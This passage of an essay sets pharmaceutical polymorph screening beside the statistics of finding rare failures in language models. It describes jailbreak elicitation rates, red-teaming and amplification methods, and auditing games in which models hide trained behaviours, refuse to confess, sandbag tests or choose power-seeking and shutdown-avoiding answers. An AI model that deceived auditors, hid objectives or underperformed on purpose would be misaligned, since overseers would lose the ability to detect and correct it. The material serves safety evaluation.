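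Independence is a better assumption for a fixed language model answering separate users, but users can still influence one another. Someone who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals) may post it online, and thousands of others may copy it. A bound on the rate calculated from earlier traffic then applies to a mix of queries that users no longer send.

### Races between crystal forms

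So far the form in question has had the solution to itself. In a screen it usually has a competitor, which may crystallise first and use up the dissolved compound. Sun and Ceder (2017), in *Induction time of a polymorphic transformation*, treat this as a race between two random waits. If the stable form nucleates at a rate J_s and the metastable form at a rate J_m, the chance that neither has appeared by time t is exp(−(J_s + J_m)Vt). Multiplying this by J_sV, the stable form's chance per unit of time, and adding up over all times gives

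P(stable form wins) = J_s / (J_s + J_m)

The volume has dropped out. Waiting longer does not help either, because the race is over as soon as the metastable form appears.

In the ritonavir example from the previous section, form I took about three hours to nucleate in a vial, and a form II with a barrier 10 kT higher would have taken seven years. But form I would crystallise in each vial after about three hours, long before form II was likely to appear. Form II would nucleate first in about one vial in 22,000, so a chemist would need about that many fresh vials to expect one success. The total waiting time would still be seven years, spread over 22,000 vials.

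Sun and Ceder use a reference barrier of 76 kT, at which an inorganic material typically forms about one nucleus per cubic centimetre per second. A competing form with a barrier 2% higher nucleates first a little under one time in five. For a barrier 20% higher, they put the chance at one in ten million, though the formula gives closer to one in four million. These figures assume that the two forms differ only in their barriers. Sun and Ceder warn that this may not hold when the dissolved molecule can take several shapes, as ritonavir can.

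Which form nucleates first is a matter of chance, so identical experiments can produce different crystals. In ten stirred crystallisations of isonicotinamide, each in about three millilitres, seven gave pure form I and three gave pure form II. None gave a mixture, as expected if the first nucleus determines the form of all the crystals in the vial.

If the stable form wins a fraction P of races, the chance that it wins at least one of n is

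1 − exp(−Pn)

A screen's detection power is its chance of finding a form that exists. Suppose that the stable form has a chance P of one in 10,000 of appearing in each experiment. A screen of 2,000 experiments, which is large by industrial standards, then has an 18% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, P times the number of experiments has to be about 3, so the chemists would need about 30,000 experiments. If all 2,000 experiments produce the metastable form, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% for P, which is correct but fifteen times the actual rate.

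The stable form has far more chances to nucleate in a factory than in a screen. A large vessel may form thousands or millions of separate nuclei, and Sun and Ceder argue that in continuous production even a one-in-a-billion event may eventually happen. A single nucleus of the stable form can be enough to replace the metastable crystals. Sun and Ceder show that once the solution is in equilibrium with those crystals, the smallest nucleus of the stable form that can survive is also just large enough to keep growing, taking up molecules from the metastable crystals as they dissolve.

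### The same race in a language model

Drawing a response from a language model is like one of these races, and refusal usually wins. The elicitation probability corresponds to P, and the formula for n draws is the same. The practical difference is that a new draw takes seconds and costs very little.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested how much checking a single response can miss. They gave 313 plainly harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models trained to refuse them. They first generated one fixed response per request from each model by taking the most probable token at every step. Then they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request.

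| Model | Requests with a harmful fixed response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which responses were harmful. With 10,000 draws per request, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if none were harmful. For Olmo, the judge flagged 17.9% of requests, so if it is equally prone to false alarms on all five models, its false-alarm rate can't be much above two in 100,000. Most of the Llama and Qwen figures would then have to be real.

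A hundred clean responses to a request would have given a correct upper bound of 3%, but they would not have shown any of this. Nor would they have shown which of two apparently safe models is closer to misbehaving.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

The rule of three uses only the fact that the behaviour never occurred and ignores how close any query came to producing it. If testers can measure a query's elicitation probability, they can distinguish a one-in-10,000 chance of the behaviour from a one-in-a-trillion chance, even when both queries produced only refusals. Jones and colleagues use the near-misses to forecast what a much larger set of queries will contain.

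They want to know the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries when they have tested only 1,000 of the same kind. They begin by converting each elicitation probability p into a score:

score = −ln(−ln p)

The inner logarithm turns a small probability into a moderate number, so 10⁻⁶ becomes −13.8. The outer logarithm spreads the results over the whole number line. A higher score always means a higher probability, and every score, including a forecast, converts back into a probability between 0 and 1.

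Next they rank the scores. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score is an estimate of the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, the second highest of the level that two in 1,000 reach, and so on. Jones and colleagues plot the logarithms of these fractions against the scores, fit a straight line to the ten highest and extend it. In effect they assume that

score of the worst of n queries = α + β ln n

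with α and β taken from the fit.

For a simplified example, take two points instead of ten. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, so that −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, or by a third. Along a straight line through these points, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with every further tenfold increase in queries.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Highest elicitation probability |
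|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

Sending the worst of the 100,000 queries sixty times would produce the behaviour about once on average. But a tester who sampled one response to each of the first 1,000 queries would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing it.

The choice of score strongly affects the forecast. In the example, the probability itself rose a hundredfold when the number of queries rose tenfold. Extending that trend to 100,000 queries would have given a forecast of 100%.

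Jones and colleagues take the straight line from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws, once rescaled, follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, gives a straight line in the tail. They expect this type because of an analogy with training. A model's loss falls along a power law as developers train it with more computation, and picking the worst of more queries is a little like optimising for longer. The analogy does not prove that the Gumbel distribution applies, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

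### How good the forecasts are

For the main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out the answer. The researchers then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base models.

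The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error because it falsely reassures developers. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually serviceable but sometimes very wrong, and there is no way to tell which from a single forecast. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

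In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one fixed sentence that gives the key fact, or of one keyword within it, because they could calculate these without drawing any responses. A model can give the same fact in many other words, so the probability of the fixed sentence is lower than the probability of a harmful answer. In a smaller test, they drew 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained the keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but 500 responses are too few to measure a probability much below one in 500, so there was less room for large errors.

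The method also worked for behaviour that no user was trying to provoke. The researchers wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the bad answer the more likely one, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was off by an average of 14 percentage points, or 0.19 orders of magnitude.

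All of this assumes that queries after release are of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model. Their results also depend partly on chance, because the line depends on the top ten queries, which would differ in another sample.

To improve the forecast, later work by Angell and colleagues replaces the fixed sentence with an estimate that covers every harmful response. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead describes fine-tuning agents so that their worst cases follow the forecast more closely. Training uses a small random set of tasks to make the forecast and a larger set to represent deployment. This may make forecasts more dependable on similar tasks, but an agent can still surprise its developer on others.

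### Probabilities too small to sample

Forecasting needs elicitation probabilities, many of which are too small to measure by counting. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, observe that a sample with no events cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. They call the task of estimating such probabilities better than sampling can "low probability estimation".

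One solution is importance sampling. The tester draws responses from a second model Q that misbehaves often, and corrects for the fact that it is not the real model P:

chance of harm = average over responses y drawn from Q of [ P(y | x) / Q(y | x) ] × h(y)

Here h(y) is 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the second model gives a harmful response half the time, and these responses are on average 0.0002 times as probable under the real model as under the second. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.0002, or one in 10,000.

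Angell and colleagues make the second model by adding a fixed vector to the first model's internal activations to steer it away from refusing. With 500 steered responses, they could estimate that the first model had about a one in 10,000 chance of giving a harmful response. At that rate, 500 responses from the first model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

Chemists have no comparable method. They can change the solvent until a new crystal form appears, but they cannot then calculate how often that form would have appeared in the original solvent.

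The corrected estimate comes out too low if the steered model hardly ever produces the kind of harmful response that the real model would give, and the sample may show no sign of the error. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary draws per request, and most agreed. But some of their estimates, as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², are too small to check with any feasible number of draws.

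Wu and Hilton kept the model fixed and varied the input. They fed random strings of tokens to tiny language models of one, two and four layers, and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top-ranked output. They ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to get correct values to compare the estimates against. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to produce the chosen token even once in most cases.

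Their importance sampling method is in effect red-teaming followed by a probability calculation: it searches for inputs that produce the token, then corrects the estimate for the search. Their alternative doesn't need to find any input that produces the token. It records the model's last internal state on ordinary inputs, splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method's weakness is that it assumes the two parts are independent, though uncorrelated parts may not be.

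Searching gave the better estimates in these tests, and both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods that do not search. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen code, but its probability is easy to estimate, at one in 2²⁵⁶, by treating the output as random. This estimate depends on understanding how the model produces its output, which nobody yet does for most behaviours of a language model.

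Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same small models and judged searching less favourably. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no input and gave an estimate of exactly zero. Wu and Hilton had corrected such zeros with a formula fitted to the known answers, which a real tester would not have. The method that recombines internal states avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. That may be the better fault in a safety test, since a false zero can do much more harm than the wasted effort of a false alarm.

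### Climbing by levels

Parulekar and Liu's own method, which comes from statistical physics, replaces one very rare event with a series of less rare ones. The tester measures how close each sample comes to the target, keeps the closest samples, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. If one sample in ten passes each of nine levels, the probability of reaching the target is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. On average, the method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token.

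Several groups have since applied similar methods to larger models and whole responses. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause generation at intervals and shift the sampling budget towards the unfinished responses that look most likely to end badly, judging by the model's internal activity. Eshra and colleagues use a method that doesn't need access to the internals. They start from random prompts and move step by step towards prompts that produce more extreme responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models write absurdly long or repetitive text, and their tests included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They stress that the estimate depends on how the prompts are generated and doesn't measure how often real users would see the behaviour.

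Excess length suits this method because it comes in degrees. A response of 4,000 words is closer to 10,000 than a response of 400 is. It is much less clear what would count as halfway to deceiving a user. One could train a separate model to recognise when the start of a response is likely to lead to the behaviour, but that model would need examples to learn from. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a behaviour with probability μ turns up only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs, so learning to recognise its early signs is also a rare-event problem.

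### When nothing comes close

Forecasting and climbing by levels both depend on near-misses, which may give no warning of a failure, as Abbott's experience shows. Abbott measured dissolution in every batch, so it had more information than a list of passes, yet Lichter reported no trend before the failures. A line fitted to the ten slowest-dissolving batches would have described ordinary variation among capsules that contained no form II, and could not have predicted what happened when form II arrived.

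According to nucleation theory, small clusters of form II should have been forming and falling apart in the capsule filling long before one grew large enough to survive. These near-misses could not be seen, because a critical nucleus contains between one and a thousand molecules and no instrument can detect one in a solution. Abbott measured how the capsules dissolved, which does not change until form II has already crystallised.

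Testers of language models are better placed, because token probabilities show some near-misses. When a model refuses a request, testers can still calculate how likely its response was to begin with "Sure". The good forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and the many requests that produced a harmful response somewhere in 10,000 draws, suggest that failures to refuse often have near-misses of this kind. Such failures are a favourable case, though, because refusal is a matter of degree and the same weakness shows faintly in many queries and strongly in a few.

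The forecast can fail badly when the dangerous queries are of a different kind from the rest, and a behaviour tied to a secret trigger is the extreme case. In the earlier example, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries was 1.7%. If one query in 50,000 also produced the behaviour 90% of the time, a test of 1,000 queries would have a 98% chance of containing none of these. Its ten highest scores would then come from ordinary queries, and the forecast would still be 1.7%. But 100,000 queries would have an 86% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones.

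Small changes of wording can have a similar effect. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each harmful request 25 times, and the paraphrases were not designed to trick the model being tested. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated chance of a harmful response was zero for a request that asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, but 14% for one of its paraphrases, which nobody could have predicted from the original request alone.

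The forecast did better with many paraphrases together. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions matched well. This was an easy test, because the second set was only a little over twice the size of the first, and a random split probably put paraphrases of the same requests in both sets.

A harder test is to forecast the worst of 10,000 queries from a sample of 100, then run all 10,000. This would show whether the line bends over that range, but it would not reveal a kind of query that is missing from all 10,000. The rule of three only limits how common such queries are, to less than three in 10,000 of the traffic with 95% confidence. Each of them may still produce the undesired behaviour every time it is run.

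## What a search has covered and what it can detect

A bound on a rate holds only for the conditions that the search sampled. Chemists have looked for crystal forms of ritonavir by several methods since 1998, and comparing their results gives an idea of how much a large search can miss.

### Two thousand tubes of ritonavir

In 2003 TransForm Pharmaceuticals, a company that automated crystallisation experiments, published a screen of ritonavir. Gardner, Almarsson and colleagues describe in *Application of High Throughput Technologies to Drug Substance and Drug Product Development* how they bought Norvir, extracted the ritonavir to more than 99% purity and divided it among 2,000 tubes with various solvent mixtures. They heated the tubes to dissolve the drug, then cooled them.

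The tubes yielded forms I and II, a new metastable polymorph, and two new crystals of ritonavir with another molecule (water in one, the solvent formamide in the other). Chemists now call the new polymorph form IV, although TransForm's publications also call it "form III" and "form V".

The form chemists now call form III, which grows from molten ritonavir, did not appear in any of the tubes. In *Ritonavir Form III*, Parent, Smith and colleagues (2023) melted form II at 127 °C and cooled the liquid to 80 °C. In one run, crystals were visible in less than eight minutes. Only a few crystals formed in five hours at 70 °C or 90 °C, and none at 100 °C. Scientists at AbbVie, which took over Abbott's drug business, independently found the same form in 2022. CCDC's *Polymorphism* attributes that discovery to luck, and a preprint also titled *Ritonavir Form III* describes coming across the form while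 looking for form II in melts.

Ritonavir's form III takes minutes to appear in the right conditions, yet 2,000 tubes of solution did not produce it, and another 2,000 might not have either. TransForm had met the same problem with paracetamol. Its chemists cooled 7,776 tubes of paracetamol solution, and crystals appeared in 723 of them. About 5% of these contained the uncommon form II, and none contained form III, which other chemists had described in 1982. Evaporating the solutions did not produce form III either, but crystallising molten paracetamol did. The chemists kept looking because they already knew that paracetamol had a form III, but they had no such clue for ritonavir.

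More than nine in ten of the paracetamol tubes produced no crystals, so they gave no information about which form would grow. The n in the rule of three is therefore the 723 tubes that did crystallise, which puts the upper limit on form III's share of crystallisations at 0.4%. Using the total number of tubes would give a limit one-tenth as high.

Coverage, the share of the relevant conditions that a search has sampled, is hard to calculate because the number of combinations grows so fast. Gardner and colleagues give an example from the search for salts of a drug. With 16 acids, 25 solvents used alone or in pairs, and three ratios of drug to acid, there are

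16 × (25 + 300) × 3 = 15,600

combinations, before anyone varies the temperature. A screen of 2,000 would cover 13% of them. Skipping some can matter a great deal. When Wang and colleagues cooled ritonavir solutions rapidly, they got form I from acetone, ethyl acetate, acetonitrile and toluene but form II from ethanol, although leftover seeds may have contributed.

Even the 13% depends on a list someone wrote. A chemist could try every solvent mixture on such a list and report full coverage without trying any of the conditions that produce form III of ritonavir.

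### Forms that chemists made but did not recognise, and recipes that failed

Kawakami and colleagues had made form III by 2014 but identified it as form IV. They obtained the crystals by keeping molten ritonavir in an oven at 60 °C for several days. Parent and colleagues later compared the X-ray patterns and found that the sample's pattern matched form III mixed with uncrystallised drug, not form IV. A search can therefore fail even after producing its target, if nobody recognises it.

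Following a published recipe may also fail to produce the expected form. *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape* (Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that chemists at Merck tried to make form IV with the solvents and temperatures that TransForm had published, but got only forms I and II. They suspected that form IV needs a very high supersaturation, and eventually found a method using capillaries (very thin tubes) that consistently gave a mixture of forms I and IV.

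Timing may also have mattered. *Solvates and polymorphs of ritonavir*, TransForm's patent (Morissette, Almarsson and Soukasene, 2007), reports that form IV crystals left in their solution at 5 °C for about 16 hours partly turned into form I. A chemist who left the tubes overnight could have made form IV and missed it. Solvent and temperature evidently did not fully specify the conditions, so two searches that recorded the same solvents and temperatures may have tested different conditions.

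A bigger screen might not have saved Abbott. Iuzzolino and colleagues take the 2003 screen as confirmation that enough attempts will produce form II, even without aiming for it, and Gardner and colleagues think the results would have spared Abbott "considerable anguish and embarrassment". But the screen took place about five years after form II had spread through Abbott's plants, so traces of it may have seeded the tubes. Byrn's team, working without seeds, had not found form II. The same 2,000-tube screen might well have been much less likely to find it in 1995.

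### Impurities that differ from sample to sample

Unrecorded differences between experiments could include impurities that lower the nucleation barrier, as the breakdown product of ritonavir may have done for form II. Chemists seldom know which impurities a solution contains. Sear's *A statistical theory of nucleation in the presence of uncharacterised impurities* therefore treats the barriers as random numbers and examines when chance differences in impurities will make one sample nucleate much faster than another.

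Because the nucleation rate depends exponentially on the barrier, a few samples with unusually low barriers can dominate the average. Suppose 999 samples in 1,000 have the same barrier and one has a barrier 10 kT lower. That sample nucleates about 22,000 times as fast as each of the others, so it contributes about 22 times as much to the total rate as the other 999 together. A chemist who tests ten samples will almost certainly measure only the slow rate and have no reason to suspect the fast one.

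Sear's model has many possible nucleation sites in each sample. The barrier at each site, measured in units of kT, comes from a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation w. The average nucleation rate per site is then

average rate = ν exp(−m + w²/2)

where ν is how often molecules at a site attempt to cross the barrier. Without the w²/2, this would be the rate at a site with an average barrier. The extra term comes mostly from sites whose barriers are about w² below the mean, which is w standard deviations. If w is 3, such sites are fairly common. If w is 10, practically no sample has one, and the average describes samples that chemists will hardly ever meet.

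Sear finds that samples behave alike as long as

w² < 2 ln N

where N is the number of sites in a sample. Impurity surfaces with a total area of 100 square micrometres might have a hundred million sites, and the limit on w is then about 6. With w = 10, Sear's formulas make the average rate roughly 2,000 times the rate in a typical sample.

The theory doesn't establish how often real solutions are this uneven. Chemists can check by measuring the nucleation rate in two samples prepared the same way. If the rates differ by more than chance would explain, further runs on either sample will not give the average rate.

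Repeated experiments on one lot of a drug are not independent evidence if a hidden form's appearance depends on an impurity in the lot. Suppose one lot in 10,000 contains an impurity that always triggers the form, and the form never appears without it. Chemists who run 2,000 experiments on a single lot have a 0.01% chance of seeing the form, the same as if they had run one. If they run one experiment on each of 2,000 lots, the chance is 18%. The expected number of sightings is 0.2 either way, but a single lot would produce either 2,000 sightings or none.

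If 2,000 clean runs each use a different lot, the rule of three gives a valid upper limit of 0.15% on the share of lots that carry the impurity. If all the runs use the same lot, the rule appears to give the same limit, but the chemists have sampled that share only once, and the exact formula with n = 1 gives an upper limit of 95%.

Repeating runs on the same lot does help if the impurity makes the hidden form possible but not certain. Suppose that an affected lot produces the form in one run out of 100. Then 2,000 runs on one lot still have about a 0.01% chance of finding it, 100 runs on each of 20 lots have a 0.13% chance, and single runs on 2,000 lots have a 0.2% chance. The chance rises as the runs are spread over more lots, but a company developing a new drug may have only a few. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking the choice of crystal form again as production grows, because impurities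 and breakdown products can act as templates for new forms. Their screen used purified drug, which may have lacked some of these substances.

### Two thousand prompts from one generator

Red-teamers often have one language model write prompts for another. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes how this can produce tens of thousands of varied failures, but does not claim that it will find every critical one. If the model writing the prompts rarely writes them in Chinese, or never writes one that requests a timeline, 2,000 of its prompts may have the same gap as 20.

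*PersonaTeaming* (2025) gives some idea of how much the prompt generator affects a search's results. Giving a generator the personas of expert red-teamers raised its success rate to 16%, about 45% higher than an existing method's. Personas of ordinary users produced prompts that were more diverse but less successful than the existing method's. The most common words in that method's successful prompts mostly reflected one style of attack, the historical scenario.

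Suppose a developer has ten prompt generators that tend to produce different kinds of prompts. Prompts from one of them cause a certain undesired behaviour 1% of the time, and prompts from the other nine never do. If the developer picks one generator at random and runs 2,000 of its prompts, the chance of seeing the behaviour is 10%. Running 200 prompts from each generator, for the same total of 2,000 prompts, raises the chance to 87%.

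Testers can find gaps in their search more easily than chemists can, because they can read the prompts and notice that none are in Chinese, while a chemist cannot list every trace impurity in a batch. But testers still have to think to check the language, just as chemists had to think of melting the drug.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

The results of a search contain some information about what it missed. If many kinds of thing have turned up exactly once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing turned this idea into an estimate. For a sample of n independent draws in which N₁ kinds appear exactly once,

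chance that the next draw is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can set aside each of the n draws in turn and check whether its kind appears among the others. It is missing only if that draw was the sole example of its kind, which is true of N₁ of the n draws.

The same result follows from algebra. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing this over all kinds and dividing by n gives the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the expected total probability of the kinds that n − 1 draws would miss.

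In the screen of ROY, at least 782 droplets produced an identified crystal, and the new form grew in one of them. If no other form appeared exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is at most 1/782. One more crystal grown under the same mix of conditions would then have at most about a 0.13% chance of being a form the screen had not produced.

For the cooled paracetamol solutions, the estimate is zero because both forms appeared many times, though the search could still have missed a form with a share below the 0.4% limit. But paracetamol had a third form, which the chemists obtained from the melt. The estimate applies only to further draws from the same source, so no calculation on the solution results could have shown what a melt would produce.

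The same is true of prompts. Suppose that 2,000 prompts from one generator bring out 12 kinds of undesired behaviour, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that another prompt from the generator would bring out a new kind is 5/2,000, or 0.25%. If a million users each sent one similar prompt, about 2,500 of them would get a kind of undesired response that the test missed. If users write different prompts, the number could be far higher.

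The estimate also depends on how testers sort the responses. A tester who counts flattery about poems and flattery about business plans as two behaviours will have more singletons than one who counts both as flattery. The estimate suits polymorphs better than behavioural modes because polymorphs can mostly be sorted by their crystal structures.

### Searching by category

Searching for categories of query rather than single queries can widen a search. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, search for category descriptions such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." One model proposes categories, another writes realistic queries for each, and the target model answers them. A separate model scores how badly each answer breaks a chosen principle, such as "The assistant should not be sexist", and the category's score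 combines the scores of its answers.

Rahn and colleagues use two methods to find worse categories. One rewards the category-writing model for high scores, so that it learns to propose more high-scoring categories. The other keeps a pool of the worst queries so far, has a strong language model describe what they have in common, and tries that description, parts of it and random alternatives as new categories. Both methods change only the categories, not the query writer, so the queries stay close to what people would type. A filter can discard queries that openly ask for bad behaviour.

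Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles and found failures that nobody had planted. GPT-4.1-Mini, asked for a list of prison survival tools, recommended an improvised blade and a homemade lockpick. Llama 3.1 8B, asked in Chinese for a timeline of technology over hundreds or thousands of years, predicted that AI would rule humanity. The researchers report that a query about future technology was far more likely to get such an answer if it was in Chinese and also asked for a sequential list. A tester who varied language and format one at a time could miss this effect, just as a chemist who tested each solvent alone could miss a crystal form that only a mixture produces.

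With the same number of queries, both methods found worse categories than random sampling did. This comparison does not show what share of the bad categories they detect, because nobody knows how many exist. The generators also learned from public collections of chat queries, so they may not write the kinds of instructions that tool-using agents receive.

### Amplifying what training changed

Testers can also make a rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a method for behaviours that a round of training has introduced or strengthened. It compares the scores, called logits, that the model gives each possible next token before and after the training, and then exaggerates the difference:

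amplified = after + α (after − before)

The setting α controls how far the exaggeration goes. Suppose training raised the odds of a harmful token over a harmless one from one in a million to one in 10,000. With α = 1, the method multiplies the odds by 100 again, to one in 100. Small shifts can also build up over the tokens of a response.

Goodfire trained a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then gave harmful answers to one unrelated prompt about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to one in 30. In another test, a small OLMo model 5% of the way through a training run refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts, while the amplified version complied once in 25. By the end of the run the ordinary model was complying once in 100 attempts, so amplification had revealed the change before ordinary sampling could detect it.

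The method can miss a behaviour that was equally likely before and after the training, because the subtraction cancels it. It also needs both versions of the model, which outsiders seldom have. If α is too large, the generated text stops making sense. Goodfire presents amplification as a way to find behaviours and warns that it overstates how often they occur, so testers have to check the original model afterwards.

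Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, have since turned amplification into a way to estimate rates. They start with a model trained to avoid some failure, which in their main example is an insecure way for a program to compare two secret codes. Two thousand responses usually contain no failures, but, as they put it, "zero is not a rate". The same point applies to published safety reports, such as the one they cite for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a figure of 0.0% for attempts to get round an automatic review.

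They reverse the change that the safety training made and continue past the original model until failures are common. In the example, going 4.5 times as far beyond the original model as the training had moved it produced 124 failures in 1,024 responses, or 12%. They then work back to the trained model, 5.5 steps away, on the assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line:

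rate in the trained model = 12% × exp(−5.5 × slope)

A slope of 1.7, for instance, would give a rate of about one in 100,000. The slope comes from the same 124 failures, because the token probabilities show how quickly each failed response becomes more likely as amplification increases.

In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The method reached rates of about one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled responses, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. Its accuracy depends on the line staying roughly straight. Because the tester has to specify the failure in advance, the method would have helped a chemist estimate the rate of form II only if the chemist already knew of it.

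Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for unknown behaviour without making the model show it. They run the model from before and after training on ordinary text, note which tokens the training made more likely at each position, and list the tokens for which this happens most often. A model trained on documents about baking may favour the word "cake" even in unrelated text. On a model with many planted biases, a single pass found words related to about a third of them.

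### Games with a known answer

To measure detection power, testers need cases where they know there is something to find. In an auditing game, one team trains an undesired behaviour into a model and other teams try to identify it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit biases in the system that graded its answers, and three of four teams found this hidden objective. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

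Auditors have done worse when they had to tell altered models from normal ones. In a game that Kocher and colleagues describe, two models deliberately did badly on certain tests and three did not. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, fewer than tossing a coin would get right on average.

In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) gave auditors pairs of small models and asked which one in each pair had been altered and how. The auditors found a hidden set of instructions without help, but they mostly needed hints when the other team had retrained a language model. One model falsely claimed that incurable diseases had cures. After a hint to ask it for stories about people with cancer, the auditors noticed that the stories tended to end happily, but they still did not work out what the model had learned.

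Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 undesired behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour to some copies with conversations that demonstrate it and to others with invented documents that describe it. They then trained each copy not to confess, using one of two methods, which produced 56 models.

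The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools and ran 16 audits of every model with each set.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the target to continue, many varied inputs | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's messages, many varied inputs | 53.2% |
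| Openings for the target's answers, many varied inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful set-ups, a second model wrote a wide range of inputs. When the agent wrote its own inputs for the same three techniques, it succeeded in about 35% of audits, no better than with chat alone. Wider coverage probably explains part of the improvement. The agent also used the tools poorly on its own, and never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the audits where it was available.

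### What a failed audit is worth

These success rates make it possible to say how much a failed audit should reassure a developer. Suppose that the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a behaviour like those in AuditBench. If an audit detects such behaviours with probability d and finds nothing, the remaining chance is

0.1 × (1 − d) / [0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9]

assuming that the auditors never raise a false alarm. With the best tools, d is 0.58, and the chance falls from 10% to 4.5%. The way the behaviour got into the model matters too. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents, but in only 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. With d at 0.222, a failed audit lowers the chance only to 8%.

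Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect, because some behaviours are much harder to find than others. The agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but its habit of agreeing with users' mistakes in only 17. If each audit with chat alone had an independent 35.5% chance of success, 16 audits would almost certainly find the behaviour. If instead half of all behaviours had a 70% chance of detection per audit and the other half 1%, the average would still be 35.5%, but 16 audits would find only about 57% of them. Repeating the same audit for a hard behaviour will keep giving a negative result, as will repeating the same experiment on a batch of drug that lacks the right impurity.

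Switching to a different tool can help more than making another attempt with the same one. With Petri's summaries, the agent found the habit of agreeing with mistakes in 41 of 64 audits, but its successes with animal welfare fell to 37. If audits were independent, two with chat alone would find the model that agrees with mistakes about 46% of the time, compared with about 74% for one with chat and one with Petri.

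Auditors also overlook evidence they already have, as Kawakami's team did with form III. One model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery. Steering models towards honesty led the agent to pursue false leads, because the steered models often confessed to things they did not do.

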